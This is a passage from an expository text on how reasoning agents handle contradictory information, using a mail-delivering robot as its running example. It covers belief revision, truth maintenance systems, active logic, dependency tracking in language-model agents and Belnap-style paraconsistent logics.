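All these methods carry the opposite risk, that a robot able to reject new information may also reject a correction. If glare on the lens has put a false belief in the core, the robot can keep that belief no matter how often correct log entries contradict it.

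### Repeated revision

The AGM postulates constrain only one revision at a time. The agent starts with a belief set and a ranking and ends with a new belief set, but the postulates do not determine the new ranking the agent needs for the next revision.

Suppose the camera and the log each send a plain report every second. By Success, the robot believes Open, then ¬Open, then Open again. Its beliefs are consistent after each report, but it keeps starting to enter and then stopping.

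Sometimes an agent is right to change its belief back and forth, because the door really is moving. Researchers call this kind of change update and distinguish it from revision. Suppose someone knows that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If they learn that there is a book, they should conclude that there is no magazine, but if they learn that somebody has just put a book there, they should not, since the magazine may have been there all along. Attaching a time to each sentence distinguishes the two cases, and it would also remove the contradiction between a camera report from 9:00 and a log report from 9:05.

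For reports about the same moment, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997:

- **DP1:** If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. A more specific later report makes the earlier one redundant.
- **DP2:** If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
- **DP3:** If K∗q implies p, then so does (K∗p)∗q. If the agent would believe p after learning q, learning p first does not prevent this.
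- **DP4:** If K∗q does not imply ¬p, then neither does (K∗p)∗q. Learning p first does not make the agent reject p after learning q.

The idea behind them is that learning p should only shift the situations in which p is true relative to those in which p is false, without changing how the agent ranks the situations within each group.

DP2 can be too strong. Suppose the robot has no opinion about the door or the lamp, then reads in a log that the door is closed and the lamp is on. A technician then tells it that the door is open. This contradicts the log entry as a whole, so DP2 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if it had received only the correction. It must therefore give up its belief that the lamp is on, although nobody questioned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that opinions differ widely on how the ranking should change.

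Another approach lets evidence accumulate. Camargo describes a family of methods that give each situation a number, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all situations numbered 0. In one method, each report of p adds 1 to every situation in which p is false, and the agent then subtracts the lowest number from all of them so that the scale starts at 0 again. Suppose an open door has the number 0 and a closed door has 2, and the log keeps reporting that the door is closed:

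| | Open | Closed | The robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 2 | Open |
| After one report | 0 | 1 | Open |
| After two reports | 0 | 0 | neither |
| After three reports | 1 | 0 | ¬Open |

This method violates Success because the robot does not believe the first report. A single bad reading is therefore less likely to mislead the robot, but an intruder can still mislead it by sending the same report three times. Camargo argues that the existing methods in this family do not capture the intuition behind AGM, and defines a new one that does.

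The problem gets harder when agents also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) adapt both sets of postulates to this case. They prove that a simple method, related to the one that gives up all old beliefs after a conflict, meets all the adapted AGM postulates and all but one of those for repeated revision. They also develop a more sophisticated method and discuss the difficulties of meeting all the postulates.

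### The cost of revising

The number of repairs can be enormous. If the robot has contradictory reports about 30 separate doors, it can settle each contradiction in two ways, so there are 2^30 repairs, more than a billion.

A ranking with no ties avoids having to list them. The robot goes through its sentences from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. In the door example, if the two rules come first, then the log, then the camera, the robot keeps the rules and ¬Open and drops Open. A base of 1,000 sentences takes 1,000 consistency tests, each of which may be slow even in propositional logic.

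Without such a ranking, revision can be harder still. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analyzed the complexity of several revision methods in 1992. According to Almeida and Casals, this line of research produced NP-completeness results and results in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems that starts with NP. As far as anyone knows, problems in the higher classes would be hard even for a program that could test consistency instantly. Revision could be this hard because a program may have to search through the acceptable repairs to find out whether a conclusion holds after every one of them, and it needs consistency tests at every step of the search.

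In first-order logic, no program can revise beliefs perfectly. A perfect program would keep the whole base whenever the new sentence was consistent with it, and would drop something whenever it was not. We could then tell whether any given base was consistent by checking what the program dropped, but no program can always determine this. A real program has to put a time limit on each consistency test and decide what to do when the time runs out. It may lose true beliefs for no reason if it drops the sentence being tested, but it can no longer guarantee consistency if it keeps the sentence.

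According to Almeida and Casals, AGM also offers little guidance on data structures and algorithms. They consider the theory of belief bases mature enough to implement in real-world agents. Their examples of working software come mostly from the maintenance of ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field such as medicine. The reasoning programs Pellet and HermiT, for instance, use a form of kernel contraction and come with interactive tools that help engineers find and resolve inconsistencies. OOPS! combines automatic checks with repairs guided by a user, whose expertise replaces the missing ranking. The survey does not systematically compare how well these programs perform.

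Software of this kind can wait for a person to choose which beliefs to give up, but a robot in a corridor may have to choose on its own. It then depends entirely on the ranking its engineer gave it.

### Agents that revise their own design assumptions

Sometimes the false belief is part of the agent's design. Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, separate an agent's a priori beliefs, the assumptions about its world that the designer built in, from what it learns by observation. When observations contradict these assumptions, an engineer would normally stop the system, correct the design and restart it. Cignarale and Kuznets want agents to make the correction themselves while they are running.

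Their argument starts from the principle that if an action is correct only under a certain condition, the agent should take it only if it believes that the condition holds. Suppose an agent should do A if the condition holds and B if it does not. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it believes both that the condition holds and that it does not, so it would have to do both A and B, even if they exclude each other. The mail robot, for example, would have to both enter and wait. Cignarale and Kuznets conclude that an agent with inconsistent beliefs cannot act correctly, which gives it a good reason to reexamine its assumptions. They could have made the argument stronger, because such an agent also believes that the conditions for every other action hold.

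In their model, an agent's beliefs are determined by the situations it considers possible, and an inconsistent agent has none left. An empty set of situations, like an inconsistent belief set, gives no guidance for a repair, so the agent builds a new set from earlier experience, altered assumptions or guesses, and also specifies how the other agents see things. They prove that this step makes the agent's beliefs consistent and leaves the other agents' beliefs unchanged. The first result follows directly from the definition, which requires the new set to contain at least one situation. Applying the troublesome observation again is a harder test of the repair.

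They illustrate this with a puzzle. Two agents receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each knows only its own number and that the two are consecutive natural numbers. The agent with 1 was taught that the natural numbers start at 1, so it announces that it knows the other's number. The agent with 2 counts 0 as a natural number. It expected an agent with 1 to hesitate between 0 and 2, and an agent with 3 to hesitate between 2 and 4, so the announcement makes its beliefs inconsistent. If it guesses that the other agent starts at 1, the announcement makes sense, and it can work out that the other number is 1. If it guesses that the other agent allows negative numbers, the announcement is still impossible, and it has to guess again.

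Cignarale and Kuznets admit that success is a matter of luck and that a wrong guess can go unnoticed. In another of their puzzles, three children play in the mud every day. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own, and they have all come to assume that at least two of them always get muddy. One day all three stay clean. Each child sees two clean foreheads, which contradicts the assumption, so she weakens it to "at least one of us is muddy" and concludes that she is the muddy one. Their father asks any child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward, and all three do. Each expected the other two to step forward, so none discovers her mistake.

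## Truth maintenance: recording the reasons for each belief

A robot may store Occupied because it believes Open. If it later gives up Open, it might still believe Occupied and cut the power for that reason. Truth maintenance prevents this by storing each conclusion with its reasons. When the agent withdraws a belief, a program follows these records and withdraws any conclusions that have lost their support.

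An agent of this kind consists of a reasoner, such as a theorem prover, which draws conclusions, and a truth maintenance system, which records how the reasoner reached each conclusion and works out which ones the agent should currently believe. The truth maintenance system's designers wanted to save work as well as avoid errors. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a puzzle with three two-way choices, each of which requires a long calculation. Trying all the combinations takes 24 calculations. A program that undoes its latest choice at each dead end needs 14, and recording which choices each result depended on removes most of the remaining waste.

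### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle described the best-known early system in 1979. It creates a node for every sentence that the reasoner considers. The node is IN if the agent currently believes the sentence and OUT if it does not. OUT means only that the agent lacks the belief, so Open and ¬Open have separate nodes and both can be OUT.

A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification. The basic kind of justification has two lists of other nodes, an IN list and an OUT list, and it is valid when every node on the IN list is IN and every node on the OUT list is OUT. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. The OUT list lets the agent assume something when it lacks evidence against it. For example, the agent can assume the camera is right unless it has reason to think the camera is faulty.

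For the door example, the reasoner might record these justifications:

| Node | IN list | OUT list |
|---|---|---|
| CameraSaysOpen | empty | empty |
| LogSaysClosed | empty | empty |
| Open | CameraSaysOpen | CameraFaulty |
| ¬Open | LogSaysClosed | LogFaulty |
| Should(enter) | Open | empty |
| Should(wait) | ¬Open | empty |
| Contradiction | Open, ¬Open | empty |

The engineer's two rules are premises and also belong on the IN lists of Should(enter) and Should(wait). CameraFaulty and LogFaulty have nodes but no justifications, so they start OUT.

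1. Before the log reports, CameraSaysOpen, Open and Should(enter) are IN.
2. The log reports, and LogSaysClosed, ¬Open and Should(wait) become IN as well. The reasoner notices the conflict and adds the last justification in the table, so the contradiction node is IN too.
3. The system traces the support for the contradiction back to assumptions, meaning nodes that are IN partly because some other node is OUT. It finds Open and ¬Open. Researchers call this search dependency-directed backtracking.
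4. It picks one of the two as the culprit, say Open, and gives a node on the culprit's OUT list a new justification. Here CameraFaulty gets the IN list "CameraSaysOpen, ¬Open". In words, the camera reported an open door and the door is not open, so the camera is faulty.
5. CameraFaulty becomes IN. Open therefore goes OUT, and Should(enter) and the contradiction go OUT with it. The robot still believes ¬Open and Should(wait), so it waits.

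If a technician later finds that the log was wrong, LogFaulty becomes IN, and ¬Open and Should(wait) go OUT. CameraFaulty also goes OUT, because its justification depended on ¬Open. Open and Should(enter) become IN again, and the reasoner doesn't have to derive them again.

Occupied would also have gone OUT at step 5, because its justification lists Open. Open ∨ Should(cut_power), the third line of the four-line proof of explosion, would have gone OUT for the same reason, whereas a classical proof cannot drop it.

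The system had no good reason to pick Open as the culprit. If it had picked ¬Open, the robot would have tried to enter. Almeida and Casals describe the systems of this period as practical but lacking a systematic theory that could ensure rational behavior, and this choice of culprit is an example. An engineer must also decide in advance which beliefs are open to doubt. If the robot stored both reports as plain premises, backtracking would find no assumption to withdraw, and the contradiction would stay IN.

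Labeling can be difficult. Suppose the robot has the rules "if the door is closed, it is locked" and "if it is locked, it is closed". Once the log's report is removed, the beliefs that the door is closed and that it is locked could keep each other IN, so Doyle's system has to rule out circular support. Some sets of justifications have no correct labeling. If a node's only justification has the node itself on its OUT list, the node should be IN exactly when it is OUT. De Kleer notes that such loops can keep the program running forever and take a lot of computation to detect.

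He also points out that resolving one contradiction often creates others, so a node may switch between IN and OUT many times before the system settles. The engineer must therefore turn off the act rule until the labeling is finished, just as during a belief revision.

### De Kleer's system

Doyle's system keeps the agent in one consistent state at a time. If assumptions A and B contradict each other, the reasoner can work with either but not both. De Kleer thought this was too restrictive, since the contradiction is a reason to avoid only those inferences that depend on both A and B. He had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption in these programs is that a certain component works, and the programs constantly have to compare incompatible sets of assumptions.

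His assumption-based system replaces IN and OUT with a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which a sentence follows. It also stores a list of nogoods, which are sets of assumptions recorded as jointly contradictory. If a set in any label contains a nogood, the system removes that set from the label.

Consider the room with the electric lock, and add a motion sensor that reports movement inside. The robot has three assumptions: the camera is right (C), the log is right (L), and the motion sensor is right (M). The reasoner records these justifications:

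- C → Open
- L → ¬Open
- M → Occupied
- Open → Occupied
- ¬Open → Locked
- Occupied, Locked → Should(cut_power)

The label of Open is {C}, and the labels of ¬Open and Locked are both {L}. Occupied has two independent supports, so its label is {C}, {M}. The label omits {C, M}, which would also support Occupied, because {C} and {M} are each enough alone. To label Should(cut_power), the system joins each set in the label of Occupied with each set in the label of Locked, which gives {C, L}, {L, M}.

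Now the reasoner records that Open and ¬Open contradict each other. The system joins their labels and stores {C, L} as a nogood:

| Sentence | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| Open | {C} | {C} |
| ¬Open | {L} | {L} |
| Occupied | {C}, {M} | {C}, {M} |
| Locked | {L} | {L} |
| Should(cut_power) | {C, L}, {L, M} | {L, M} |

The label that remains for Should(cut_power) makes sense, because if the log and the motion sensor are both right, somebody is locked in. The discarded argument relied on the door being open to show that somebody was inside, and on the door being closed to show that they could not get out.

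Conclusions reached by explosion disappear in the same way. If the reasoner used the four-line proof to derive Should(ring_alarm), the "or" sentence in line 3 would have the label {C} and the conclusion would have {C, L}. Once {C, L} is a nogood, Should(ring_alarm) has an empty label, which means no known consistent set of assumptions supports it.

The robot still cannot act on every sentence with a nonempty label, since those sentences include Should(enter) with {C}, Should(wait) with {L}, and Should(cut_power) with {L, M}. It has to choose a set of assumptions to act on. De Kleer's system leaves that choice to the reasoner.

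A premise follows from the empty set of assumptions. If the robot stored Open and ¬Open as premises, the empty set would be a nogood. Since every set contains the empty set, every label would become empty and the robot would have no advisable actions. In classical logic, the same premises would make every action advisable. De Kleer recommends treating this case as an error and reporting it to the user.

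### How labels grow

Three assumptions form eight sets, counting the empty one. The nogood {C, L} rules out two of them, {C, L} and {C, L, M}. With n assumptions there are 2^n sets, so checking each one is impossible for large n. De Kleer nevertheless considers his system practical with 1,000 assumptions. Labels list only the smallest supporting sets, and when most sets are contradictory, a small nogood usually rules out many of them.

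In the worst case, even the minimal sets are too numerous. Suppose a building has 30 doors, each with a camera and a contact switch, and either instrument is enough to show that its door is closed. The building is secure if all 30 doors are closed. Representing this takes 60 assumptions and 61 justifications, but the label for "the building is secure" contains one set for every way of choosing one instrument per door. That is 2^30 sets, or more than a billion. None of them contains another, so the system cannot drop any.

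De Kleer argues that such cases are hard to construct unless setting up the problem takes an exponential amount of work or the problem has exponentially many solutions. The building example has many solutions. An agent that only wants to know whether it can lock up for the night needs just one of them, and Doyle's system would find it easily. De Kleer says his system is best suited to finding all solutions and that making it stop at fewer takes extra effort.

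### Recording only what a proof used

João Martins and Stuart Shapiro developed a similar design in the 1980s. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* (Shapiro, 1987) describes their logic, called SWM, and SNeBR, a program that uses a version of it. Every sentence in SWM has an origin set, which contains the hypotheses used to derive it, and a restriction set, which lists the sets of hypotheses known to contradict the origin set. Before the program combines two sentences, it checks that their hypotheses do not include a known contradiction. Once it has both Open and ¬Open, it can no longer combine a conclusion from the camera's report with one from the log's, but it can still reason from each report separately.

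The origin sets have to be accurate, but ordinary rules of inference can easily add hypotheses that a belief doesn't depend on. Suppose the robot believes Open because of the camera and Cold(boiler) because of a temperature sensor. It joins the two into "Open and Cold(boiler)", whose origin set contains both hypotheses. Then it splits the sentence again and gets back Open, which now seems to depend on the temperature sensor too. If Open later leads to a contradiction, the program might stop trusting the temperature sensor, which had nothing to do with the door.

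SWM prevents this with rules adapted from relevance logic, which requires premises to contribute to the conclusion. When the program joins sentences with different origin sets, it tags the result, and it may not split a tagged sentence. According to Shapiro, every origin set therefore contains all the hypotheses that the derivation used and no others. (A roundabout derivation may still use more hypotheses than a shorter one would have needed.)

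The program can even contain a hypothesis that contradicts itself. Shapiro's example is the assumption that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Once the program derives this contradiction, it no longer combines the hypothesis with any other sentence. A user can still explore what follows from the hypothesis alone.

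### What the labels guarantee

When Martins and Shapiro's program finds a contradiction in a set of hypotheses, removing any one hypothesis in the contradiction's origin set makes the rest "not known to be inconsistent". The rest may still be inconsistent, and de Kleer's guarantee has the same limit.

Let J be all the justifications that the reasoner has recorded so far, including those that lead to contradictions, and let E be a set of assumptions that contains no nogood. A sentence follows from E and J if and only if E contains one of the sets in the sentence's label. The labels therefore list every minimal supporting set and no incorrect ones, but only relative to J, so they don't reflect anything the reasoner could have derived but hasn't.

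De Kleer's system cannot detect that Open and ¬Open contradict each other, because it treats each sentence as a symbol without inner structure. The reasoner has to report the conflict, and contradictions that are harder to find can stay unreported for a long time. If the log contains Sealed, as in an earlier example, the reasoner reaches ¬Open only through a chain of 20 other rules. Until then, {C, L} is not a nogood, and it remains in the label of Should(cut_power). Truth maintenance greatly reduces the work of handling a contradiction once the reasoner has found it, but the robot still needs to search for contradictions as much as it did before.

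A missing justification also causes errors, since a conclusion that the reasoner stores as a premise will survive the loss of its support.

### Actions already taken

Suppose at 9:00 the robot derives Should(cut_power) from the assumptions C and L and cuts the power. At 9:01 the reasoner finishes the chain of 20 rules and derives a contradiction from C and L. The system removes {C, L} from every label, and the robot no longer believes that it should cut the power, but the power to the floor is still off.

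Truth maintenance can give the robot exactly the beliefs it would have had without the mistake, but it cannot undo what the robot did to the building. Turning the power back on is a new action that needs its own proof, and it won't recover the work people lost when their computers went off. Unlike a program that solves puzzles, an agent with an act rule can withdraw a wrong step without consequences only if it hasn't yet acted on it.

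The robot should also store its own past actions as premises, as it does sensor readings. If it recorded "the power is off" with Should(cut_power) as the only justification, withdrawing Should(cut_power) would withdraw that belief too, and the robot would have no reason to turn the power back on.

An engineer can reduce the risk by requiring more checks before actions that are harder to reverse. The robot might enter a room as soon as it has a proof, but cut the power only after another search for contradictions. The label shows which assumptions the action rests on, so for the power cut, the reasoner could start with what follows from C and L and ignore the boiler. However, waiting could harm somebody who really is locked in.

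### Active logic

In Doyle's design, the reasoner stops while a separate program resolves a contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) object in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* that resolving a conflict takes the same knowledge of the world as any other reasoning. To decide whether to trust the camera, for example, the robot may need to know that the sun is low and the lens faces west. They propose a single process that draws conclusions, notices contradictions and resolves them.

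Step-logic, an early form of active logic, treats inference as something that takes time. It describes what the agent believes at step 1, at step 2 and so on, whereas logicians usually study everything that eventually follows from a set of sentences. At each step the agent applies its rules once to its beliefs from the previous step, and not every belief carries over. For instance, the agent must not carry over "It is now step 5", and designers can also stop it from carrying over a sentence that directly contradicts another.

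With a simple set of rules of this kind, the door example might go as follows.

- **Step 1:** The robot has Open, ¬Open and the engineer's two rules.
- **Step 2:** It notes that it had a direct contradiction about Open at step 1, and it carries over neither Open nor ¬Open. By modus ponens from step 1, it also has Should(enter) and Should(wait).
- **Step 3:** It can reason from the note and decide, for example, to look at the door again.

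The four-line proof of explosion fails because it takes two steps. At step 2 the robot could have Open ∨ Should(cut_power), but by then it no longer has ¬Open, which it would need to derive Should(cut_power) at step 3. But if the same report appeared in the log again at step 2, the robot would have both sentences and could finish the proof. The designer has to restrict disjunction introduction anyway, because Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis want only finitely many conclusions at each step, and the unrestricted rule yields infinitely many from a single sentence.

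Distrusting only the contradictory pair is also not enough in the room with the electric lock. At step 2 the robot derives Occupied from Open and Locked from ¬Open. Occupied and Locked do not contradict each other, so they carry over, and at step 3 the robot concludes that it should cut the power. With a record of dependencies, the robot would have removed both. In active logic, the robot can also reason about the current time and the note that records the contradiction, so an engineer could add a rule that it must not cut the power within ten steps of a contradiction. Should(enter) and Should(wait) are a more immediate problem, because they appear at the same step as the note, and an act rule without a delay would already carry out one of them.

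*Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) gives a theory of what such an agent's beliefs mean. Classical semantics doesn't help here because it interprets beliefs by the situations in which they are all true, and no situation makes both Open and ¬Open true. The theory starts from the idea that a set of beliefs seems consistent to an agent until it notices a contradiction. It represents this with an apperception function, which attaches numbers to the sentence letters in the agent's beliefs. For example, Open might become Open¹ and ¬Open become ¬Open². These contain different letters, so they can both be true, as if the camera and the log had reported on different doors.

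They show that some numbering of this kind makes any set of beliefs about the world consistent, and they use this to redefine logical consequence and soundness. Under the new definitions, explosion is no longer sound, but every classically sound rule is still sound when the premises are consistent.

This result shows that an agent can reject explosion and keep ordinary inference from consistent beliefs. It covers one agent with propositional beliefs about an unchanging world. It does not show that the agent will notice a contradiction before it acts or give up the false belief. In this theory, two sentences are in "direct contradiction" only if one is the other with "not" in front. The robot whose log reports Sealed would therefore have to derive ¬Open, one step at a time, before it had a direct contradiction.

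### Dependency records for language-model agents

In 2026, several researchers applied these ideas to agents that use language models to book travel, publish software or answer questions. They tested for outdated support, where an agent keeps relying on something after the reason for it has gone. They did not test for explosion, and none of these agents chooses its actions by running a classical prover on its memory.

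Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, tests whether a model can withdraw the right actions from a plan. In one of his illustrations, action A needs evidence p, action B needs either p or other evidence q, and action C needs neither. If p turns out to be false, the agent should withdraw A and leave B and C alone. It may resume A only after a repair that addresses the original problem. Withdrawal applies only to pending actions, so it doesn't undo the effects of actions the agent has already carried out.

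The prompt gave the models the full list of dependencies, and at every step they chose one of eight options for each action, such as "proceed", "verify" or "withdraw". A deterministic program generated the correct answers. Abouzahra ran three open-weight models on 350 scenarios with three prompts, for a total of 3,150 episodes. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support, never correctly resumed an action, and got every answer right in only one episode. With the main prompt, Llama-3.1-8B withdrew nothing. Qwen2.5-7B proposed forbidden actions in fewer episodes than the other two models (31–50%, against 78–95%), but it often chose to verify or decline when it should have proceeded.

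These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what leading models can do. After fine-tuning on similar scenarios, even the smallest one withdrew 63% to 86% of the actions it should have. But a version trained on simpler scenarios, without examples of surviving alternatives, also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support, like B in the illustration. An ordinary program can follow recorded dependencies without error, so it seems better to use one for this part of the work.

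PACMI (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records how the memories in an agent's long-term memory depend on one another. Each memory is in one of four states: active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded, and the program follows the recorded dependencies to find memories that relied on it, such as restaurant recommendations. It keeps the text of every memory so that it can still answer questions about where the user used to live. A rival method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of such historical questions correctly.

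On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly and the best rival 90%. This is weak evidence that dependency records help, because much of the gain came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without that check, accuracy fell to 83%. When the researchers stopped the program from following dependencies, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0574). Each case had only six memories, so the model usually received the new information anyway. The researchers also supplied the dependencies by hand.

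A system called Tether has to find the dependencies itself, and its test is harder. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent checks a software library and remembers that it passed. The library depends on a component signed with a certain key. Many conversations later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. Everything in the agent's memory was true when it was written, but when the user then asks the agent to publish the library, it finds the old record and does so.

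Tether makes the agent's memory record the exact versions that each successful check depended on. Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these records and changes "passed" to "unsettled" wherever some support has failed or has a newer version. The agent then has to check again, but "unsettled", like OUT in Doyle's system, does not mean that the library is bad.

In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the objects that had failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of them (4 of 1,364) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding all earlier results after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

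These figures are for conversations in which users stated the dependencies in the same session as the check. The agent published 9.4% of the failing objects when users stated the dependencies in an earlier session and 22.1% when they stated them later, because some of the dependencies were missing from the memory. Across all three timings, the agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects with incomplete dependency records, but only 1 of the 370 with complete records.

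## Paraconsistent logics: reasoning without explosion

Consistency checking, belief revision and truth maintenance leave the robot's logic classical and are meant to prevent or remove contradictions. An engineer can instead give the robot a paraconsistent logic, which lets it keep reasoning while both reports about the door are still in its knowledge base.

Logicians have worked on paraconsistent logics since about 1910, often for philosophical reasons. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nuel Belnap argued for using one in a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from what many people have told it. Some of those people will disagree, and Belnap thought a small disagreement about one subject should not lead the machine to conclusions about another.

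### Belnap's four values

Classical logic gives every sentence one of two values, true or false. Belnap used four, which describe what the computer has heard about a sentence and not how things really are:

- **t:** somebody has told it that the sentence is true, and nobody has told it that the sentence is false.
- **f:** somebody has told it that the sentence is false, and nobody has told it that the sentence is true.
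- **b (both):** it has heard that the sentence is true and that it is false.
- **n (neither):** it has heard nothing either way.

For the mail robot, Open has the value b.

The values of longer sentences follow from a few rules. ¬P counts as true if P counts as false, and as false if P counts as true. P ∧ Q counts as true if both parts count as true, and as false if at least one part counts as false. P ∨ Q counts as true if at least one part counts as true, and as false if both parts count as false. Since a sentence can count as both true and false, or as neither, these rules give the following tables.

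| P | t | b | n | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬P | f | b | n | t |

| P ∧ Q | Q = t | Q = b | Q = n | Q = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = t | t | b | n | f |
| P = b | b | b | f | f |
| P = n | n | f | n | f |
| P = f | f | f | f | f |

| P ∨ Q | Q = t | Q = b | Q = n | Q = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = t | t | t | t | t |
| P = b | t | b | t | b |
| P = n | t | t | n | n |
| P = f | t | b | n | f |

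Combining b and n with "and" gives f, which may look odd at first. Suppose Open is b and the robot has heard nothing about Locked. Then Open ∧ Locked counts as false because the log contains a denial of Open, and it does not count as true because nobody asserted Locked. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which uses the same table for "and" and verifies its algebraic properties in Lean, describes this as a pessimistic way to combine two kinds of ambiguity. Other readings of the values lead to other logics. In *How a computer might think*, Basu (2026) takes n to mean "not known yet", which makes it behave differently from Belnap's n.

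Logicians call t and b the designated values, because a sentence with either value counts as at least true. A set of premises entails a conclusion if every assignment of values that makes all the premises designated also makes the conclusion designated. If t and f were the only values, this would be the classical definition.

### A counterexample to explosion

Classical logic has no counterexample to the inference from Open and ¬Open to Should(cut_power), because no situation makes both premises true. With four values, we can construct one by letting Open be b and Should(cut_power) be n. Then ¬Open is also b, so both premises are designated and the conclusion is not.

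The same assignment shows where the four-line proof of explosion goes wrong. Open ∨ Should(cut_power) has the value t, so disjunction introduction is still valid. Disjunctive syllogism is invalid, because it would derive the undesignated Should(cut_power) from that sentence and ¬Open, which are both designated. The rule works only if ¬Open rules out Open, and here it doesn't, because the robot has heard both. Each of Hewitt's other routes must also contain an invalid step, since valid steps never lead from designated premises to an undesignated conclusion.

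The counterexample is an instance of a general principle called variable sharing, by which one sentence entails another in Belnap's logic only if they have a letter in common. This holds because, if two sentences share no letters, we can assign b to every letter in the first and n to every letter in the second. By the tables, a sentence whose letters are all b is itself b, and one whose letters are all n is itself n. The first sentence is therefore designated and the second is not.

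The same method works for a whole knowledge base. We give b to every letter that occurs in it and n to all the others. Every stored sentence is then b, but if none of them mentions cutting the power, Should(cut_power) is n. The robot therefore cannot prove that it should cut the power, however many contradictions it has stored. In classical logic, Craig's theorem guarantees this only for a consistent knowledge base. Here the robot doesn't have to find the contradiction first, and a faster processor or a longer search would not produce a proof.

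### The price at the door

The robot also has to get its mail delivered. If the engineer writes the rules as "or" sentences, as for a resolution prover, the knowledge base is:

- Open
- ¬Open
- ¬Open ∨ Should(enter)
- Open ∨ Should(wait)

Let Open have the value b and every Should sentence the value n. Then all four stored sentences are designated but no Should sentence is, so the robot cannot prove that it should enter or wait, let alone cut the power. It needs a fallback, such as calling the engineer.

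That may be reasonable while the reports conflict, but the robot cannot prove that it should walk through an open door even when there is no conflict. Suppose the log has sent nothing and the robot has stored only Open and the two rules. The same assignment is still a counterexample, because entailment covers every assignment, including those in which Open is b even though the robot has no report of ¬Open. The most it can prove is (Open ∧ ¬Open) ∨ Should(enter), or "either the information about the door is contradictory or I should enter".

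*Belnap-Dunn Logic and Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases with Null Values* (Middelburg, 2023) solves this problem by adding a conditional, written ⊃, to Belnap's logic. P ⊃ Q has the value of Q if P is designated, and t otherwise. Modus ponens is valid for this conditional, so a robot can prove Should(enter) from the rule Open ⊃ Should(enter) and the camera's report alone.

With both reports, the robot can prove Should(enter) and Should(wait). It still can't prove Should(cut_power), because b ⊃ b is b and the earlier argument applies unchanged. But if the act rule requires only a proof, the robot will carry out whichever action the prover reaches first, so it may walk into a closed door.

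The value of a conclusion also does not show that it rests on a disputed report. If Open is b and both Should(enter) and Should(wait) are t, all the stored sentences are designated. A robot that checked only Should(enter) would see no sign of the conflict over Open.

The room with the electric lock is more dangerous. If the engineer writes its three rules with ⊃, the robot can still combine the two reports to prove Should(cut_power). Containment does not help because a stored rule mentions cutting the power. These logics guarantee that a contradiction will not spread to unrelated subjects, but the robot may still act wrongly on the subjects the contradiction does affect.

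The new conditional also has to be weaker than the classical one in that it does not support modus tollens. The robot cannot infer ¬Open from Open ⊃ Should(enter) and ¬Should(enter), because Should(enter) might be b. If the engineer added contraposition to fix this, explosion would return by one of Hewitt's routes.

### Keeping informants apart

A logic that Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948 handles the electric lock differently. It treats a body of information as a discussion in which each participant is consistent but may disagree with the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence holds in such a discussion if it is true in at least one participant's view. With the camera and the log as participants, Open and ¬Open both hold, but Open ∧ ¬Open does not, because it is not true in either participant's view.

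In this logic, two sentences can hold without their conjunction holding. The robot in the lock example can derive each of Occupied and Locked, but it cannot derive Occupied ∧ Locked, so the rule about cutting the power does not apply.

This protection depends on how the engineer writes the rule. Jaśkowski's conditional means "if some participant says that P, then Q", so the rule "if the room is occupied, then, if the door is locked, cut the power" takes the two facts one at a time, and the robot still cuts the power. The restriction can also block good inferences. If a motion sensor correctly reports that someone is inside and the log correctly reports that the door is locked, a robot that cannot combine the reports will leave that person locked in.

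### Three families of paraconsistent logic

Most paraconsistent logicians want to keep classical reasoning wherever there is no contradiction, but they disagree about what to give up. The table compares three well-known families.

| Logic | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Priest's LP | Disjunctive syllogism, and modus ponens for conditionals of the form ¬P ∨ Q | Every logical truth of classical logic |
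| Relevance logics | Conditionals between unrelated sentences as logical truths, and disjunctive syllogism for ordinary "or" | Modus ponens for a new conditional, and disjunctive syllogism for a stronger "or" |
| Da Costa's C₁ | Disjunctive syllogism and proof by contradiction, except for sentences marked consistent | Everything in classical logic that does not involve negation |

Graham Priest's LP, the "logic of paradox" (1979), is Belnap's logic without the value n. Every sentence is t, f or b, so Open ∨ ¬Open is always designated and the robot can reason by cases. Suppose it has no information about the door but has two rules, written with ⊃, under which it should go slowly if the door is open and should go slowly if it is not. It can prove in LP that it should go slowly, but not in Belnap's logic, because Open might be n, and then neither rule applies. Middelburg first used a version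 of LP for databases that may contain contradictions, then changed to four values to allow for missing entries as well.

Priest believes that some contradictions are true, such as the one that arises from "this sentence is not true". An engineer can use LP without agreeing, by taking b to mean only that the robot has conflicting information.

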